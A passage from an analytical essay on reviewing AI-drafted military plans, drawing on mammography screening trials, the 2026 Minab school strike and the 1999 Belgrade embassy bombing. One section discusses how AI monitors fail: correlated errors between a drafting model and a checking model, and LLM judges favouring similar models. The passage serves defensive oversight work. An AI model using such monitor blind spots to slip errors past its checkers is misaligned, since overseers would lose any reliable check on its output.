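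Good flags make this problem worse because they leave fewer errors among the unflagged claims. In the elusion example, a fifth of the flagged claims were wrong, compared with about 1 in 50 of the rest. If officers miss 30 per cent of the errors in the unflagged claims they sample, a measured elusion rate of 2 per cent means a true rate of about 2.9 per cent, or 14 unflagged errors instead of 10. Tests with seeded errors may understate how many errors officers miss, because seeding makes errors more common and so easier to catch.

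### AI-supported screening

More recent results are much better. In MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme, AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, reports that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, and that the AI group required 44 per cent less reading. In an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, 1.5 per cent of each group had a false positive, according to *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

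The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next appointment. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook cancers it didn't flag, interval cancers should have been more common in the AI group. They were 12 per cent less common, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial is the strongest evidence that directing attention can improve overall detection, because it involved real patients and a disease that was rare in both groups.

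The trial doesn't show the effect of the AI's marks alone, because it also changed the number of readers. In addition, at least one person read every mammogram, whereas the staff in the worked example leaves 450 of its 600 claims unread.

### Why the results differ

The accuracy of the marks probably explains much of the difference. In the study by Alberdi and colleagues, the software marked the right place in only 10 of 30 cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that a current system gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers detected at screening, but to only 44.5 per cent of interval cancers, which screening had missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), AI marked the right place in 16 of 46 interval cancers and the wrong place in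 11. A staff should therefore test its flags on errors that earlier reviews missed, as well as on those that reviewers caught.

False alarms matter as well as misses. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4 per cent of the marks made by older software. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that when so many marks are false, a reader can learn more from the absence of a mark than from its presence. If a staff flags too much of a plan, its officers may learn to ignore the flags but still trust the unflagged parts.

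Time pressure may also have contributed. Skitka's students had ten seconds to notice a gauge in the red zone while also steering, whereas an officer reviewing a plan can return to a claim. None of these experiments compared the same marks with and without a deadline, so they can't show how much of the harm came from haste. Evans and colleagues note that people miss rare targets even with unlimited time, so more time wouldn't solve the problem completely.

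Bad marks seem to do more harm when targets are rare. Kunar describes earlier research that found this for incorrect cues. But cancer was rare in the Swedish trial too, and detection still improved, so rarity alone doesn't make marks harmful.

How far this applies to text is less clear. In *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*, Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues tested people on Space Shuttle data displays, which are closer to text than mammograms are, with correct, incorrect or no highlighting. Whether the highlighting was correct affected how quickly people found information, and correct highlighting helped on badly laid-out displays. But finding an item on a screen is much simpler than noticing that a march time is impossible.

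### Reading before the flags appear

One remedy is to have officers read the plan before they see any flags. Kunar tested this order with 20 students who had a little training in spotting cancers. They searched sets of 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. Marks flagging possible cancers were in the right place for 60 of the cancers, in the wrong place for 20 and absent for 20. In one condition, the marks appeared with the image. In the other, students gave an answer first, then saw the marks and could change their minds. They missed fewer cancers when the marks came later, particularly when the marks were wrong, and raised no more false alarms. Students who saw the marks later also looked at each image twice, which may explain part of the gain.

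Late flags shouldn't be optional. In a separate experiment, students who could choose whether to see the marks did so on only 34 per cent of images. They missed 32 per cent of cancers, compared with 26 per cent when the marks appeared automatically, although their false alarms fell from 30 to 17 per cent. A missed error in a plan can do far more harm than an unnecessary check, so fewer false alarms usually don't justify more misses.

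People may read less carefully if they know flags are coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of an image before the marks appeared than when they expected no marks. Instructions may not be enough to prevent this. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to look at the films before the prompts, but they had both in front of them. Review software could instead hide the flags until an officer has recorded any doubts about the draft.

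At ten seconds a claim, a first reading of the whole plan would also take as long as about 17 of the 50 sample checks. If the basic order contained 150 of the claims, reading only that would take 25 minutes, or as long as about four checks. The shorter reading seems easier to justify, though it leaves the annexes unprotected.

### Separate readers for flagged and sampled claims

A staff can also give the sample to officers who never see the flags. Poller, Zheng and colleagues tried a version of this in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (2002). One radiologist ignored every cued region and searched the rest of the image, with cues covering either 90 or 50 per cent of the abnormalities. With only one reader, the study can't show whether the arrangement would work for others.

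Better evidence supports keeping human and machine judgements apart. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A low risk score from the AI therefore couldn't reassure a radiologist who had seen something suspicious. If the score passed a set limit, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had picked it out. This triple reading did better than the conventional method.

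The staff in the worked example has enough people to divide the work in this way. Two of the five officers could check the 50 sampled claims from a plain copy, taking two and a half hours each, and then join the other three for the last half-hour on the flagged claims. The sample would still contain few errors, so the officer who draws it could mix in ten flagged claims without identifying them. With the error rates from the elusion example, this would raise the share of wrong claims in the pile from 2 per cent to about 5 per cent. The staff would have to leave the ten extra claims out of the elusion calculation and allow another hour to check them. None of the studies described here tested this mixture.

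The label on unflagged claims may also affect what reviewers notice. *The message matters* (2024) reports that changing the wording of a computer's yes-or-no recommendation affected how well people detected rare cancers. "Not yet checked" would be a safer label for an unflagged claim than "no issues found", because it gives an officer who doubts the claim no reason to dismiss those doubts.

A headquarters can test all of these arrangements on an old exercise order containing known errors. It would randomly assign officers a flagged or plain copy, allow both groups the same time, and compare how many of the unflagged errors each group finds. If the officers with flags find fewer, the staff can repeat the test with late flags or separate readers before relying on either in an operation.

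## How errors get past the flags

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

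People kept the target records and approved the strike, with help from the Maven Smart System, the platform that combines data for headquarters. Although no agent drafted the plan, the case is relevant to plan review because people reportedly missed the error at several stages of checking, and because the targeting system had displayed a warning that its intelligence was old.

### From an old record to a strike

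In *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore (2026) used satellite images to trace for CNN how the school was separated from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The two shared one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, and in December 2025 dozens of people were apparently playing in its courtyard. Two sources told CNN that US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

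The Los Angeles Times reports that at least one analyst had noticed the changes and logged them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record.

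Accounts of the imagery are hard to reconcile. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old images that didn't show the school. Those images would date from about 2019, but commercial images from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch. Either the officials' images were older than reported, or they showed the building but didn't make its use obvious.

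In July, CNN reported that commanders had set aside alerts in the military's target-development platform telling users to re-verify old intelligence (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and higher-threat sites first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two sources who attributed the commanders' decision to "expediency" and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian summary of CNN's report, adds that a senior officer had to approve any flagged site before it could join the strike list. If so, senior officers approved the sites despite the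 alerts.

The staff had little time. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, the Los Angeles Times reports, and Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. The command had cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one, and the team didn't review the Minab site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and officials can't say whether it would have raised doubts about the target.

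All of this comes from unnamed officials describing an investigation that the Pentagon hasn't published. CNN's sources say commanders knew the intelligence was old. Bloomberg's sources, as The New Indian Express recounts, say there was high confidence at every stage of review that the site was military. Both accounts could be true. The people who set the warnings aside may not have passed them to the people who reviewed the target, or everyone may have assumed that a building known for ten years as a naval headquarters still was one.

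### Palantir's denial and the case against the people

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government does have primary responsibility for the data, but that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

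Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. His sources blame the people who compile target lists over many years and missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Even Iranian business listings included the school, according to a Reuters report he cites. The Minab compound was a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance, and people would normally have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Unless those reviewers compared new images with old ones, they had little reason to doubt the record.

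Albergotti wrote in March, six months before Bloomberg's sources named over-reliance on AI as one of the causes. His explanation for the wrong record holds up well, but his claim that AI would have caught the error is harder to assess because he found no evidence that anyone had used it to check. Accounts of what the AI did also differ. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says it summarised documents and that the Minab site was probably on a list that predated it.

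Relying on software can do harm even when the software doesn't cause the error. If officers believe that Maven checks for old data, they have less reason to check themselves, and if Maven has no such function, nobody checks. A headquarters can find these gaps before an operation by writing down which person or program is supposed to catch each kind of error, then planting an error of each kind in an exercise. Planting an out-of-date site record would take minutes, and would have shown Central Command's staff whether their expectation was right.

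### The investigation and the new procedures

According to Cohen, an officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, and the command has held them since. His sources said leaders had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told him the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. It doesn't appear to have come out. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

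The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

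A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't judge how much safer the process has become without knowing how many anomalies the functions missed or how many of their alerts were false. Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. If an analyst removes a school from one strike list but nobody corrects the record, the next staff to use that record can put the school back on a list.

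### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The United States had made a similar mistake without any AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a House committee that July that the CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. It had the street address, but an officer estimated the building's position from the numbering on nearby streets. That method was unsuited to the purpose, and it gave the location of the embassy instead.

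The target then went through checks that should have revealed an embassy at that position. But the embassy had moved in 1996, and although some American officials knew where it was, none of the databases that the reviewers used had its new location. Tenet told the committee that the process was circular, because the reviewers tested the target against information that contained the same error. An intelligence officer who suspected that the CIA had picked the wrong building raised his doubts before the strike, but it went ahead.

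In Belgrade the targeters had the wrong location for their target, while in Minab they had the right location for a building whose use had changed. The checks failed for much the same reason in both cases, and more reviewers would have made little difference if they had all consulted the same records.

Errors also get through when a ranking leaves scope distortions unreviewed, when a draft inherits them from its baseline, or when a flag distracts a reviewer from the next sentence. The two bombings suggest other ways errors get through, and each needs a different remedy.

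### Minor claims behind lethal actions

A site record is a dull piece of data, and a reviewer who weighs it by itself will give it a weight near zero. But when a strike nomination relies on the record, an error in it can kill a hundred children. The weight should therefore pass backwards from the strike to the record:

weight of a claim = its own loss + the sum of (dependence × weight) over the claims it supports

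Dependence is the share of the supported claim's loss that would follow if the supporting claim were wrong. Suppose the river-crossing plan nominates a building on the far bank for an artillery strike, with these invented figures:

| Claim | Own loss | What it supports | Dependence | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike nomination: shell the building | 100 | – | – | 100 |
| Site record: the building is an enemy headquarters | 0 | Strike nomination | 0.9 | 90 |
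| Image report: the site hasn't changed | 0 | Site record | 0.8 | 72 |
| Ammunition count at the gun position | 5 | Strike nomination | 0.05 | 10 |

The site record has no weight of its own but gets 0.9 × 100 = 90 from the nomination. The dependence is 0.9 rather than 1 because something else, such as a scout who can see the building, might still stop a mistaken strike. If the record has a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, and a six-minute check would prevent the harm 9 times in 10, the record's review value rises from zero to about 0.68 per minute.

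This calculation also gives reviewers a better rule for how far to trace a claim's supports: they can follow a chain until the weight falls below some limit. Stopping at direct supports, as with the commander's decisions, would miss the image report, which is two steps from the strike and still weighs 72. A weight of 100 drops below 10 in two steps if the dependence at each step is 0.3, but is still 59 after five steps if the dependence is 0.9.

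Adding up the weights counts the same loss twice when an error can reach a decision by two paths. Suppose the site record supports two claims, that the building is a headquarters and that no civilians use it, each with a dependence of 0.9. Both claims support the strike, also at 0.9, so each weighs 90. The formula gives the record 81 + 81 = 162, although the most that can be lost on the strike is 100. The staff should count that loss once and multiply it by the chance that an error in the record reaches the strike by at least one path. If the paths are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.19 × 0.19, or 96 per cent, so the record weighs 96. If the error always takes both paths or neither, the record weighs 81. Capping the total at 100 is a quick but crude correction.

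A large total can be correct. If the same record supports four strikes on four different buildings, a single error in it could cause four separate losses, so a weight of 360 is right. One six-minute check of the record protects all four strikes.

Mapping the links takes time. If each of the 600 claims rests on three others, there are 1,800 links, and an officer who spends ten seconds rating each one would need five hours, a third of the staff's 15. Tracing back only from the lethal actions is much faster. Five strikes traced back two steps have 60 links, which take ten minutes to rate. The drafting agent could list the links as it writes, but it may leave out a source it relied on or name one it didn't use, so an officer would need to test some of them. Any rating of how strongly one claim depends on another is a guess, and broad bands such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are probably as precise as anyone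 can be.

Passing weight backwards would also change which records analysts refresh first. Suppose a mobile launcher has a 1 in 2 chance of having moved since the last report, and a missile that hits the empty field it left wastes 2 units. The expected loss is 1 unit. Suppose also that a fixed building has a 1 in 50 chance of having become a school, and that striking it would then mean a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is 2 units, so on these figures the building's record should be refreshed first, the reverse of the order analysts reportedly followed before the war. The comparison is slightly unfair to the analysts, because a launcher that escapes can also fire at American troops. If that raises the loss from a miss above 4 units, the launcher should come first again.

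### What the draft leaves out

Reviewers can't flag a fact that is missing from the draft, just as they can't flag an unstated assumption. If a draft had been built on the Minab target record, every claim in it could have matched its source, and the draft would still have omitted the school.

A staff can make some omissions visible by deciding, before it opens the draft, what the plan must state about every lethal action. For a strike on a building, the entries could be its current use, the date of the latest image and who read it, the nearest school or hospital, and where somebody looked for signs of civilian use. Software can flag any blank entry without judging its importance. But an agent will readily fill a blank with plausible text, so each entry needs a date and a source that an officer can open.

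Ten strikes with four entries each would add 40 claims to the plan. At six minutes each, checking them would take four hours, more than a quarter of the staff's time. A fixed list also covers only the omissions its writers thought of. A list with entries for schools and hospitals won't reveal that refugees moved into a warehouse last week.

An open search, in which one person spends a fixed time looking for any reason not to strike a target, can find problems that are on no list. If each search took 15 minutes, 1,000 targets would need 250 hours. Central Command's former ten-person civilian harm team could have finished in two and a half ten-hour days, while the one remaining member would have needed 25. The planners reportedly had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days, so on this assumption the old team might have managed it. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders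 ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that officials later refilled a handful of the posts.

Both Albergotti and The Decoder suggest that software could do the first pass by comparing targets with public maps and listings, which would sharply cut review hours. It would work best for places with signs, websites and business listings, and worst for places missing from public maps, such as an unmapped village school.

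### Checks that use the same source

When a reviewer compares a draft with the database that the agent used, agreement shows that the agent copied correctly, not that the database is right. The reviewers in the Belgrade case mistook such agreement for evidence that the database was right. Checking several documents can lead to the same mistake as easily as checking one if they all rely on a single old report.

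Confirmation from an independent source makes a record more likely to be correct. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 site records in a database are wrong. A copy of the database will match all 1,000, so 10 per cent of the confirmed records will still be wrong, however many copies the reviewer consults. A separate source might match 855 of the 900 correct records and only 10 of the 100 wrong ones. Of the 865 records it confirms, about 1.2 per cent would be wrong.

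To get this benefit, the staff has to know where each source came from. Each important claim could therefore list the origin and date of its evidence, and a reviewer would count separate origins instead of documents. For a strike, at least one check should use evidence that didn't pass through the target database, such as a new photograph or a report from someone who has been there. The date matters as much as the origin, because two independent photographs of a naval base would both be out of date if they were taken in 2013.

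New evidence takes equipment and time to gather and check. A drone that photographs a building on the far bank can't watch the enemy battalion at the same time. In the example above, the separate source catches 90 wrong records but also conflicts with 45 correct ones, which leaves 135 to investigate, a third of them false alarms. Public information is also open to deception, because an enemy who knows that a school listing will delay a strike can invent one. A listing should therefore prompt a closer look, not automatically remove a target.

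Disconnected systems add to the problem. The US government did have independent evidence on Minab, and linking its databases would have brought the analyst's note to the targeters. But linking could also destroy the entries' independence over time, if staff begin copying entries from one system into another and reviewers count both as separate evidence. It would be better to keep the original entries separate, display them together and flag any disagreement. Someone must then be responsible for resolving the disagreement and correcting the record.

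### Models that miss the same errors

A headquarters may use one model to draft the plan and another to decide which claims to flag. If both misread the same sentence in the engineers' report, the plan will contain an unflagged error. The risk depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges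 gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

These studies used older models and general test questions, so they don't show how often two models would make the same mistake in a military plan. Two models that both misread a map reference may well give different wrong values, since thousands are possible, and the disagreement would expose the mistake. Still, the results undermine the assumption that a second model provides an independent check.

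Simple arithmetic shows how much that assumption matters. If the drafting model gets a share p of claims wrong, the checking model misjudges a share q, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of claims that both get wrong = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Suppose the drafting agent and the checker each make errors on 5 per cent of claims. A draft of 600 claims then contains 30 errors on average. The checker misses an average of 1.5 of them if its errors are uncorrelated with the agent's, and about 16 if the correlation is 0.5. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent in both cases, so a headquarters that measures only overall accuracy won't notice the difference.

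Asking the drafting model how confident it is helps even less, as the pilot by Park and colleagues suggested. A model that has misread a table will not necessarily report low confidence in its reading.

Using a checker from another developer should reduce the overlap somewhat, and giving it the original sources without the draft should reduce it further. Fixed rules can handle checks that don't need a language model. For example, a program can compare a photograph's date with today's date without misreading it as a model might. For everything else, the safeguard is human review of a random sample of unflagged claims, which doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

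A second flagging model also adds flags. If two models each flag 100 claims and 40 of those overlap, reviewers have 160 claims to check. At six minutes each, that takes 16 hours, an hour more than the staff has for the whole review. The headquarters would also have to get the second model approved for classified networks. It should first test whether the model adds anything by giving it 40 errors that the drafting agent made in old plans and 40 of similar difficulty that officers made. If the model catches 32 of the officers' errors but only 18 of the agent's, it probably shares many of the agent's blind spots.

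### Warnings that commanders set aside

CNN reported that in the Minab case the system flagged the old intelligence and people overrode the flags. Better flagging can't solve this by itself. Not every override is reckless, because an alert about old data means that a record might be wrong, and most old records of buildings are probably still right.

The number of alerts isn't public, but they may have covered a large part of the target list, since much of the intelligence was more than ten years old. If 600 of 1,000 targets carried an alert and re-verifying each took an hour, a staff with 100 hours could check only a sixth of the flagged targets. Alerts on more than half the list do little to show which targets need those hours, and a commander under orders to strike tomorrow will be tempted to dismiss them all at once.

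Dismissing the flags on old records all together hides the size of the risk. A 2 per cent chance that a record is wrong may look acceptable for one important target, but across 600 targets it means 12 wrong records on average. An officer who approves 600 overrides with one signature should at least see the expected number of errors.

The staff could make the warnings more useful by ranking them. An old record for a building in a town would rank above one for a radar station on a bare hilltop, because an error in the town record would do far more harm. With 100 hours, analysts could re-verify the 100 records with the highest review value. Sorting the records takes some time, and 500 old records would remain unchecked, some of which will be wrong.

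A stricter rule for lethal actions could keep a target with an open warning off the list until somebody refreshes the record, unless a named commander overrides that specific warning and writes down why the strike can't wait. A second officer, who isn't responsible for the number of targets struck, could be allowed to send the case higher. Such a rule would have slowed the opening attack on Iran. Planners wanted to paralyse the country's military before it could respond, and a strike postponed by two days might have hit an empty headquarters. Delay matters less for a fixed target such as a pier than for a missile boat, which can leave harbour overnight.

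People need a similar way to raise doubts. The officer who questioned the Belgrade target had no formal way to do so. A planning staff could let anyone place a hold on a strike and require a named person to answer it by a deadline. The deadline has to be short because some holds will be mistaken, and each one delays a strike that may be protecting troops.

A commander can't learn from any of this whether past overrides were sound. In May, the head of Central Command told the Senate there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, according to Hernandez (2026) in *US military still probing deadly attack on Iranian girls' school*. He also said the Pentagon hadn't investigated a New York Times report that verified damage to 22 schools. A commander can't estimate an error rate for the other strikes from one investigation. Cohen's sources also said Central Command had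 restricted the Minab interviews to a handful of officers, although the findings could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

A headquarters could instead draw 20 overridden warnings at random after each operation and have analysts find out what was at each site. At an hour each, the checks would take 20 hours but use no planning time. If all 20 records prove correct, the error rate could still be as high as 15 per cent by the rule of three, so the staff would need to pool results from several operations before relaxing its rules.
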